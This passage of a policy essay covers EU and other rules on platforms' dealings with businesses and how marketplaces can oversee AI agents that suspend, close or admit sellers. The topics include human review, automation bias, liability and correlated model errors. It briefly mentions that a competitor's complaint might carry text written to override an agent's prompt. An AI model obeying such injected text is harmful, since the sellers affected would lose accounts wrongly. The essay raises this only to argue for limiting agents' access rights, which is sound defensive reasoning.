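Another way to cover an AI assistant is to treat it as a search engine. The P2B Regulation protects businesses whose websites appear in search results even if they have no contract with the search company, though it protects them far less than it protects marketplace sellers. Its main requirement is that the search company explain how it ranks results.

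In March, Göhsl thought that an assistant such as ChatGPT might also fall outside this category, because a search engine directs users to other people's websites, while a language model may answer from its training without referring to any source. This objection is weaker when the assistant searches the web and links to what it finds, as it usually must to recommend a product at its current price.

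On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA because it had a declared average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 it must meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks that its service and algorithms pose to minors, fundamental rights and elections.

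The DSA and the P2B Regulation define a search engine in almost the same words, as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would therefore find it difficult to accept the label under one law and reject it under the other. The DSA designation does not formally decide whether ChatGPT is a search engine under the P2B Regulation, and it doesn't help classify an agent that searches only a few chosen shops.

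A shop gains less from the designation than it might expect. The text of the DSA requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons, and requires online platforms to handle complaints, take part in outside dispute settlement and explain their recommendation systems. A search engine has none of these duties merely because it is a search engine. The DSA's preamble even excludes the owners of indexed websites from the count of a search engine's active users, on the ground that they do not actively engage with the service.

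OpenAI must still publish ChatGPT's terms and, because ChatGPT is a very large service, submit it to independent audits. These duties may reveal a general problem, such as a tendency to ignore small shops, but they don't entitle any individual shop to a reply. If OpenAI also stores and displays product listings that merchants send it, that part of the service may count as hosting, and those merchants would have a much stronger claim to be told the reasons for a decision.

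### The DMA review and virtual assistants

The European Commission published its review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. Many respondents to its consultation had asked it to apply the law more fully to AI. The Commission concluded that the DMA was working and needed no amendment for now. It promised to assess further whether it should designate some AI services as virtual assistants. The DMA already contains that category, but none of the 23 listed services belongs to it.

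The DMA could close part of the gap without new legislation. It defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. The definition does not mention a contract with the businesses whose services the user reaches. The DMA's definition of ranking covers the prominence that a virtual assistant gives to goods, even if it presents only one result. A company designated under the DMA could not favour its own products over a competitor's in such a ranking.

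A provider might object that a shop which never signed up isn't offering its goods "through" the assistant, as the definition of ranking requires. Designation would also cover only the largest companies. A ban on self-favouring doesn't help a shop whose delivery terms the assistant has misread.

The review's caution was reasonable because the main duties had applied to the designated companies for only about two years. The Commission is already checking how companies use AI within services on the list, so an AI agent that ranks offers on Amazon's marketplace is covered now. It is still unresolved whether the law covers separate assistants that shoppers use instead of visiting the marketplace.

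### The proposed repeal of the P2B Regulation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus. It argued that the newer DSA and DMA largely cover the same issues, so platforms have to follow two sets of rules when one would be enough. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, puts the expected savings in administrative costs at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers a whole package of reforms and doesn't show how much businesses would save from this repeal.

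A few provisions would stay in force until 31 December 2032, including the rules on suspending and terminating businesses, the complaints system, national enforcement, and the definitions of a business user, an intermediation service and a search engine. The rules on terms and conditions, ranking and platforms favouring their own products would end as soon as the new law applied.

Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to full repeal in an informal discussion document, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*. They accept that some provisions duplicate others but argue that full repeal would leave small businesses without protections that the newer laws do not replace. They want the main protections to continue permanently.

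Their best argument concerns decisions where nobody has broken a rule. The DSA complaints system covers action against illegal material or breaches of a platform's terms, while the P2B system also covers technical faults and other measures that affect a business. Suppose a booking site decides to drop every hotel with fewer than ten rooms. It hasn't accused the hotels of anything, so they could not use the DSA to demand reasons, but the P2B Regulation would entitle them to reasons and advance notice.

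The four governments also note that the DMA covers only designated companies and that the Commission enforces it centrally. Under the DSA, the country where the platform is based is mainly responsible for supervision. The P2B Regulation lets authorities in the affected business's own country act, and some of the four report a notable number of complaints about ranking and self-favouring. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how widely businesses use these rights.

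In other cases, the P2B Regulation and the DSA do overlap. If a large marketplace suspends a seller for listing counterfeits, both require it to give reasons, and one well-drafted duty would be enough. The DSA also requires all but small platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendation systems, which repeats much of the P2B rule on ranking. But that DSA duty does not cover search engines. Repealing the P2B Regulation entirely would therefore remove the rule most likely to give a shop some information about how ChatGPT chooses between websites, just as more shoppers begin to rely on such services.

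The Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, and the European Parliament must both agree to any change. By June 2026 the Council was moving away from full repeal. Its draft that month, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept most of what the four governments had asked for and dropped the 2032 deadline.

| Subject of the P2B rule | Commission's proposal | Council draft, June 2026 |
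|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions (Article 3) | Repeal | Keep |
| Suspension and termination (Article 4) | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |
| Ranking (Article 5) | Repeal | Keep |
| Disclosure of self-favouring (Article 7) | Repeal | Keep |
| Disclosure of limits on offering better terms elsewhere (Article 10) | Repeal | Repeal |
| Internal complaints (Article 11) | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |
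| Mediation and lawsuits by business associations (Articles 12 to 14) | Repeal | Repeal |
| National enforcement (Article 15) | Keep until the end of 2032 | Keep |

*Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the country then chairing the Council of the EU, adds that the Commission would have to review the remaining rules every three years.

The draft also weakens a tactical argument for changing the DMA. Göhsl argued that repeal would delete definitions the DMA relies on, so legislators would have to write new ones and could then include AI agents. But the Commission's proposal keeps those definitions until the end of 2032, and the Council's June draft keeps them with no end date, so legislators can still update them but no longer have to.

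The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), describes it as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on the same subjects and does not mention the P2B Regulation. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the last disputes before the agreement were about other matters, such as trade secrets. The June compromise on P2B has therefore probably survived, but a company planning around it should check the wording in Council document 14756/26.

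Parliament has not yet taken a position on the repeal. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, and in early October its political camps still disagreed widely, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Cornelißen (2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects a decision in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council cannot start before then.

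The P2B Regulation still applies in full in December 2026, so a marketplace that stopped giving notice of terminations because of the proposal would be breaking the law. The Commission and the Council's June draft would both keep the rules on termination until at least the end of 2032.

### Japan and the United States

Japan has regulated platforms' dealings with sellers since 2021, under its Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms. The government designates large services, which must disclose their terms, including the main factors in their rankings. They must also report to the economy ministry each year on how they treat businesses. The ministry evaluates the reports and publishes its findings. The first designations covered the shopping sites of Amazon, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan and the app stores of Apple and Google.

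The Japanese law relies more on public reporting and pressure from the ministry than on detailed prohibitions. Its size thresholds exclude the small platforms that the P2B Regulation covers. For an online shopping mall, the original threshold was ¥300 billion in yearly domestic sales, so the law would not cover a specialist marketplace that dominates a small trade.

The United States has no general federal law that entitles a marketplace seller to notice, reasons or an appeal. Sellers rely mainly on their contracts and antitrust law, and occasionally on state rules such as California's fair procedure doctrine.

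One federal statute, the INFORM Consumers Act, regulates sellers' access to marketplaces, but its purpose is to expose thieves and counterfeiters. Since June 2023 it has required marketplaces to collect and verify the identity, bank and tax details of sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over a year. If a seller does not supply the details within ten days of a notice, the marketplace must suspend the seller. An American marketplace therefore has a federal duty to warn sellers before suspending them in this one situation.

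## Deciding what the agent may do without a human

Whichever laws apply, a company has to decide how much its agent may do before an employee gets involved. The agent can advise and leave the decision to staff, act unless someone objects, or act alone.

### From advice to acting alone

An agent that only advises might report that a seller's invoices look forged, and the account stays open until an employee suspends it. If staff can veto its decisions, the agent announces that it will suspend the account in, say, four hours, and does so unless an employee stops it. An agent that acts alone suspends the account at once, and staff review samples, totals and complaints afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for the human's position: "in the loop" for approving each decision, "on the loop" for monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over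 the loop" for setting goals and reviewing overall performance.

The difference between an agent that only advises and one whose decisions staff can veto matters most when staff are busy. If an agent proposes 600 suspensions a day and staff can review 200, an advisory system leaves 400 proposals waiting, and some fraudsters keep selling. Under a veto system, those 400 sellers are suspended without anyone having reviewed their cases.

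These labels come from systems that show a person one score. A language-model agent may take twenty steps before it closes an account, and nobody can usefully approve each one. A better approach is to let the agent read files freely and require approval for the steps that affect the seller.

How much freedom to give it depends on what a mistake costs before someone corrects it, and on how much the correction restores:

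L = d × t + p

Here L is the loss from a wrong decision, as in the cost test, d is the loss per day, t is the number of days until correction, and p is the loss that remains after the decision is reversed. If a seller earns £300 a day, a wrongful suspension of 30 days costs £9,000. If the seller also returns to a lower search position and loses another £3,000 in sales, the total is £12,000. A suspension corrected within a day costs £300 and probably little more. A company that corrects mistakes quickly can therefore safely delegate more decisions to the agent.

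### One marketplace's table of powers

A mid-sized marketplace might divide its powers as follows. The amounts are invented.

| Power | Loss if the agent is wrong | What the agent may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an offer for a day | About £40 | Act alone | The offer returns after 24 hours, and only an employee can hide it again |
| Suspend an account | £300 a day, plus any lasting fall in sales | Recommend, and hide the suspect offers in the meantime | An employee on duty decides within four hours |
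| Close an account | £20,000 or more, much of it permanent | Recommend | Two employees must agree after the seller has had a chance to reply |
| Hold the seller's money | From almost nothing to the whole business | Announce a hold on disputed orders and apply it after two hours unless an employee objects | Three days; an employee decides on anything longer or larger |

Without the limit on hiding offers, the agent could remove an offer for a month by hiding it 30 days in a row. Hiding a seller's bestseller for a day in the week before Christmas also costs far more than £40, so the marketplace should let staff veto it.

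Holding a seller's money by mistake can do harm that returning it all later won't undo. A seller with a balance of £12,000 and wages due on Friday may go out of business before the money is released. If only three orders, worth £240 in total, are in dispute, holding £240 protects the buyers as well as holding the whole balance would.

The table also needs a limit on volume. A badly worded prompt that hides 5,000 offers for a day costs sellers £200,000, even though each mistake is small. If the agent has to stop and ask a human after 200 offers, the loss is £8,000.

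The marketplace should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights. If its login cannot close accounts, the agent will not close one even if it misreads a prompt telling it never to do so, or if a competitor's complaint contains text written to override that prompt.

### The EU rule for platform workers

The strictest existing rule on human decisions protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers, drivers and cleaners. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their accounts or contracts, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The staff who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override those systems, and the platform may not punish staff for doing so.

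The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. A freelance translator who gets jobs through an app is a small business, and once the rule is in force, the app's agent can't lawfully suspend the translator's account on its own. The Directive doesn't give a candle seller on a marketplace this protection, because the seller uses the marketplace to sell goods and the marketplace doesn't organise the seller's work. For marketplaces, EU law mostly requires human involvement only after a seller complains.

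Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 to do so on time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch noted in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use this one against a platform.

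Simet and Bacciarelli also describe a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These figures are self-reported, but they may explain why legislators wanted a person to decide.

The Directive does not specify how much that person has to do. An employee who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation has formally taken the decision. A Dutch court had already considered this problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's rule against significant decisions by software alone.

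### The Uber drivers' case

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the allegation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process as Uber explained it in court. Software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then considered each case, and internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings before confirming or ruling out fraud.

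The first court accepted this account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court noted that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, and called their work "meaningful human intervention". On paper, the procedure was stricter than the one many companies use to dismiss an employee.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had spoken to before making a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised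 the drivers' lawyer.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. An interview can produce a fact the software doesn't have, such as a road closure that explains a detour, and it leaves a record that someone asked.

TaxiPoint reported that Uber still said people had reviewed the decisions, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. A company in the same position would need better records, showing for each case what the reviewer saw, what they checked independently, and whether the affected business had a chance to reply. It should also know how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation.

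A larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

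If the decision survives the appeal, a short suspension can count as a significant decision. The marketplace in the table therefore has good reason to have an employee decide on every suspension, since some of its sellers will be sole traders whom Article 22 protects.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Requiring a human decision helps only if the human notices when the agent is wrong. People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency researchers call "automation bias."

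The evidence from courtroom predictions is discouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people who had the final say after seeing the advice predicted more accurately than people who got no advice, but less accurately on average than the algorithm alone.

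Professionals make these mistakes too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases with advice from a language model. One randomly assigned group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with errors planted in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, although all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the first group.

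The design of the review task also affects how often people correct the AI's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI, according to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many review screens create this problem because an employee can approve a suspension with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. A marketplace could ask for one sentence of reasons for either decision.

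Automation bias isn't inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. The four studies without it all recruited experts and gave them tasks like those they did at work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check.

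Marketplace staff may be more like those online workers than like the experts, especially if their employer judges them by how many cases they complete, as a former employee said Amazon did. A reviewer who must finish 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is not enough time to phone a wholesaler about an invoice.

### Green's objection and the conditions for useful review

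In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that govern how public bodies use algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that officials should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the output instead of on the people who chose the system.

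A marketplace could make the same mistake. If tests show that its agent is wrong in 30 of every 100 suspensions it recommends, it should fix the agent or stop using it, rather than hire reviewers to catch the errors. If the reviewers catch half of them, 15 honest sellers in every 100 cases still lose their accounts, even though the marketplace can truthfully tell them that a person approved the decision.

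Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This is a sensible order for a company too. His argument is less convincing as a reason to drop the legal requirement for human involvement. Without that requirement, the Amsterdam drivers would have had no ground for challenging how Uber decided, and Uber would have had no reason to explain what its risk team did. The requirement was useful there because a court examined the quality of the review.

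Defenders of human review reply that it works when the reviewer has enough time, separate information and the authority to disagree. The best evidence that separate information matters comes from American bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10% did better. The successful judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking detail.

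*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how fairly a recruiting process treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The algorithm's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters reviewed them, and was highest when recruiters searched by hand after seeing the recommendations. This also suggests that people contribute more when they can look beyond the algorithm's list, although the study measured gender balance and not whether the recruiters chose good candidates.

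For a marketplace, separate information could be the seller's reply, a call to the supplier or a test purchase. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't discover that the agent misread the invoice. Authority means that the reviewer can reinstate a seller without a manager's permission and without missing a productivity target. Time depends partly on money, but if the agent can hide offers on its own under the table of powers, the staff who would have checked those cases can spend half an hour reviewing a closure.

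The marketplace can then measure whether the review works. The earlier account-closure example assumed that 5 decisions in 100 were wrong without a human check and 2 with one, so reviewers caught three errors in five. If they catch only one in five, the check prevents £20,000 of losses and costs £25,000. With these figures, the check is worthwhile only if reviewers catch at least a quarter of the agent's errors.

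To find the real share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, the marketplace can mix old cases with known answers into their work and attach a wrong recommendation to each. Reviewers who reject 12 of 40 wrong recommendations are catching 30%. The marketplace should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. This method suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether an invoice is genuine. Judgements such as whether a price is "exploitative" may have no agreed answer to measure reviewers against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the same difficulty about fairness in hiring.

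### Who answers for the agent's decision

The principal answers for what its agent does, whether or not an employee approved it. Companies have occasionally argued otherwise. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

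In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that passengers had no reason to trust one more than the other. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

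The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not one that made decisions about businesses. But a later California statute, AB 316, is similar. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

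The software's supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened candidates for employers. The judge reasoned that Workday could count as the employers' legal agent because they had allegedly given its software a task that their own staff would otherwise have done. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

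A seller who sues over a wrongful removal needs a legal ground, such as breach of contract. But the seller should not have to find out whether the mistake came from the marketplace's prompt, the model or an outside supplier's data. The marketplace chose all three and can claim compensation from its suppliers under its own contracts.

Within the company, the manager who approves the table of powers should answer for its results. Reviewers should answer for careless work, but not for mistakes caused by a time limit they did not choose, such as 72 seconds per case.

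Responsibility is harder to assign for a buyer-side agent, because the agent acts for the shopper but its provider controls how it chooses. If the agent misreads a shop's delivery terms, only the provider can correct the error for every customer, so the provider should receive the complaint and fix the mistake.

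## Admitting or refusing applicants

Unlike a business that loses its account, an applicant has no record of sales and reviews to cite when it argues that the decision was wrong. A gatekeeping agent has to use the documents and first offer to predict how the applicant will behave. If the agent refuses a good business, that business never gets to show that the prediction was wrong.

### From application to probation

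Marketplaces, app stores and purchasing departments take applicants through much the same steps. Each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | What the agent checks | How it can refuse a good applicant | A cheap correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the business exists and the applicant may act for it | The passport shows a maiden name and the bank account a married one | Ask for another document |
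| Eligibility | Written conditions, such as insurance or minimum turnover | A manufacturer wants three years of accounts from a two-year-old supplier | Accept references from existing customers |
| Review of the offer | The product listing, the app or a sample | A craft shop's glue gun sets off a check for weapons | Name the phrase and let the shop resubmit |
| Decision | The results so far | A score falls just below the cut-off | Send close cases to an employee |
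| Probation | The first weeks of trading | A late courier causes two complaints in ten orders | Wait for more orders before judging |

Companies should publish the eligibility conditions so that businesses that can't meet them don't waste time applying or hand over a passport unnecessarily. Most of the other corrections involve asking the applicant to fix a problem instead of refusing the application. App stores already do this for many technical faults. For example, a developer whose app crashes during review can fix the bug and resubmit the app.

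Probation lets a company admit applicants it is less sure about. A marketplace might limit a new seller to 50 orders a month and release payment only after delivery, and a manufacturer can place a small trial order. If a good seller is worth B and a bad one does harm H, admitting an applicant is worthwhile when the chance that it is bad is below B / (B + H). If B is £500 and H is £5,000, the marketplace should refuse anyone whose chance of being bad is above 9%. If probation cuts H to £500, the marketplace can admit applicants with up to a 50% chance of being bad.

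The terms must also state what ends the probation, for example completing 100 orders with no more than two justified complaints. Otherwise the limit on orders has the same effect as a permanent demotion.

AI shopping services have begun to set admission terms too. Merchants can send OpenAI a file of their products for ChatGPT to show shoppers. Earlier in 2026, the American law firm FBT Gibbons reported that only approved partners could do this. They had to supply their catalogue in a set format, and OpenAI warned that it might remove products or stop showing sellers that violated its policies. A shop outside the programme may still appear if ChatGPT finds its website, but the shop has less control over what ChatGPT reads.

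A business that the assistant approves may still be unable to make a sale, because payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard set their own conditions for purchases by AI agents. FBT Gibbons advises companies to record whether each condition exists for safety or for competitive advantage. This is useful because a company that records "fraud prevention" as the purpose of a rule can later check whether the rule prevents any fraud.

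### Agoragentic's automated approvals

Agoragentic, a small marketplace for services that AI agents can use, publishes an unusually detailed account of its automated decisions. Ordinary code first validates a new listing and tests whether the service responds. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then scores the listing using its description, price, category and information about the seller. A high score can lead to approval after further tests in an isolated environment, and a low score can lead to rejection. Listings that score in between are meant to go to a human reviewer. If Claude is unavailable, listings are meant to wait for manual review.

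Claude also assesses listings that enough users have flagged, and a very low score can suspend a listing automatically. Sellers can email the support address, but according to Agoragentic's policy, "a formal human appeal and response deadline are not presently guaranteed" unless a contract requires them.

Sending uncertain cases to staff is a sensible use of their time if the model is usually right when its scores are extreme. But a good seller with a very low score then has less access to human review than a doubtful seller with a middling score. And if staff review only the middle cases, they won't find out how often the lowest scores are wrong. Reviewing the low scores too would take a small marketplace little time. If it rejects 20 listings a week and each review takes ten minutes, the total is under three and a half hours.

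### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

When a marketplace admits a bad seller, it finds out from buyers' complaints and refund requests, but it gets no such evidence when it refuses a good one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the company learns the outcome only for the applicants it selected.

This example uses invented figures for a marketplace that receives 10,000 applications in a year. In practice, no one could know the figures in the second row.

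| | Honest | Dishonest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Refused | 3,100 | 1,900 | 5,000 |
| All applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The agent was right on 68% of all applications. The marketplace believes the agent is 98% accurate because 98% of the sellers it admitted were honest, but that figure leaves out the refusals, 62% of which were wrong. The agent turned away 3,100 honest businesses, almost four in ten of the honest businesses that applied. Admitting every applicant would have been right 80% of the time, but would also have let in 2,000 dishonest sellers.

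Watching the admitted sellers more closely would not reveal the mistake, because the first row would be the same if all 5,000 refused businesses had been dishonest.

The marketplace can estimate how many refusals were wrong by admitting a small random sample of the businesses its agent refuses. If it grants probationary admission to 200 of the 5,000, about 124 (62%) should turn out to be honest, which would suggest that about 3,100 of all the refusals were wrong. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the true number is probably between 2,800 and 3,400.

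The test also lets in about 76 dishonest sellers. If probation limits the harm from each to £200, the total cost is £15,200. If an honest seller brings in £300 of commission a year, wrongly refusing honest sellers costs the marketplace £930,000 a year and the sellers much more.

A computer must pick the sample at random, because employees would tend to choose the most promising applicants and make the agent look worse than it is. The staff who judge the outcome shouldn't know which sellers are in the sample, or they may watch those sellers more closely. The marketplace should also leave out applicants with forged passports or dangerous products, so that the result covers only refusals that depend on judgement.

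Random admission is too risky for some goods. A carmaker can't fit brakes from a rejected supplier to find out whether the rejection was a mistake. It can instead give a random sample of refusals to an experienced buyer, who phones each supplier's customers and has its parts tested. This costs more per case and shows less about how the supplier would perform over time, but it will catch obvious mistakes.

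Without the test, all 5,000 businesses would stay out, though applicants might still complain that it admits 200 of them by luck. A marketplace that discovers 62% of its refusals were wrong should change the agent's instructions or threshold and invite the rest to apply again.

The test matters more if the marketplace retrains its agent on past results. An agent that refuses every shop from one region gets no new evidence about those shops, so retraining can't correct it.

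### When several gatekeepers use the same model

A wrong refusal does less damage if the business can go elsewhere. Suppose three marketplaces each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only one good business in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model in the same way, they will all refuse the same one in ten. Among 10,000 good businesses, the number refused by all three rises from 10 to 1,000. None of the marketplaces would notice this by testing its own agent, because its own error rate would still be 10%.

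Research on other tasks shows that AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, it found people whom every available system misclassified, and improvements to individual systems rarely reduced these shared failures.

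Buying models from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Neither study followed real businesses through several applications, so the size of the effect on sellers is unknown. In the closest real case, which involves employment, Derek Mobley sued Workday over its screening software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was turned down for all of them, but the court has not established why.

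A shared model may be more accurate and can keep the same fraudster out of every marketplace. But even if it wrongly refuses only 5% of good applicants instead of 10%, it shuts 500 businesses out of all three marketplaces, compared with 10 when the mistakes were unrelated. Human reviewers therefore need separate information even more when a marketplace uses a popular model. The marketplace also should not treat a refusal elsewhere as proof of a problem, since that refusal may have come from the same model. Dr Potvin had a similar difficulty without any AI when other insurers dropped him after MetLife did.

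### Fair access terms under the DMA

European law gives refused applicants less help than existing sellers. Under the P2B Regulation, a platform must make its terms available before a business signs up, but the duty to give reasons for a suspension protects businesses already using the service. Article 6(12) of the DMA goes further for a few very large services. Their operators must give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access, and publish those conditions along with a way to settle disputes. The European Commission assesses whether the conditions comply.

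The duty covers only app stores, search engines and social networks on the Commission's DMA list, such as Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and TikTok. It doesn't cover Amazon's marketplace or Booking.com, and it wouldn't cover a virtual assistant even if the Commission designated one.

According to the DMA's preamble, conditions are unfair if they give the platform an advantage disproportionate to the service it provides. The Commission can compare them with the terms of other app stores, or with those the same company applies in other countries or to its own services. Under the preamble, Article 6(12) does not create a right of access. Apple can still reject an app, for example, but it can't charge one developer an unjustified fee that similar developers don't pay.

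An AI reviewer could apply a fair rule unevenly. An app store can test for this by giving its agent the same app under different developers' names and comparing the decisions.

### Meta's exclusion of AI assistants from WhatsApp

The best-known current dispute over access terms involves WhatsApp, a service outside Article 6(12). Until January 2026, AI companies could offer their assistants on WhatsApp through the interface that Meta provides for businesses. These assistants included ChatGPT and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on competing general-purpose assistants, and it took effect on 15 January (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*), leaving only Meta's own assistant.

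Italy's competition authority widened an investigation of Meta to cover the new terms in November 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The European Commission opened a case in December. In March 2026 Meta let competitors return for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban. For example, an assistant that earns two cents from an average conversation and pays Meta five cents for it would lose money, even though Meta had formally admitted it. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was unsustainable but gave no figures, so her claim is hard to check.

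On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. The Commission said it acted before finishing its investigation because competitors might suffer irreparable harm (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the final decision or, at the latest, June 2029. Meta objected that OpenAI and other huge companies could now use a paid product for free while many European businesses still paid (quoted in Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

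Meta's complaint would better justify charging large users a reasonable fee than banning all of them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that a dominant company refusing access for the first time generally breaks competition law only if competitors can't do without that access. Regulators can more easily object when a company withdraws access it has already given. This distinction protects businesses that have built on an open service, but it may also make companies more reluctant to open one. Steptoe adds that none of the DMA's duties fitted the case.

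Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that on 20 October the Commission published its full decision, which rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The appeal and the main investigation remain open. Meta has some reason for hope because the Court suspended a 2001 interim order against the data company IMS Health within months.

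### When the applicant is an AI agent

Unlike the WhatsApp assistants, which asked for access, an AI shopping agent can enter a marketplace through a customer's account without applying. The assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can search and buy on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, alleging that the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

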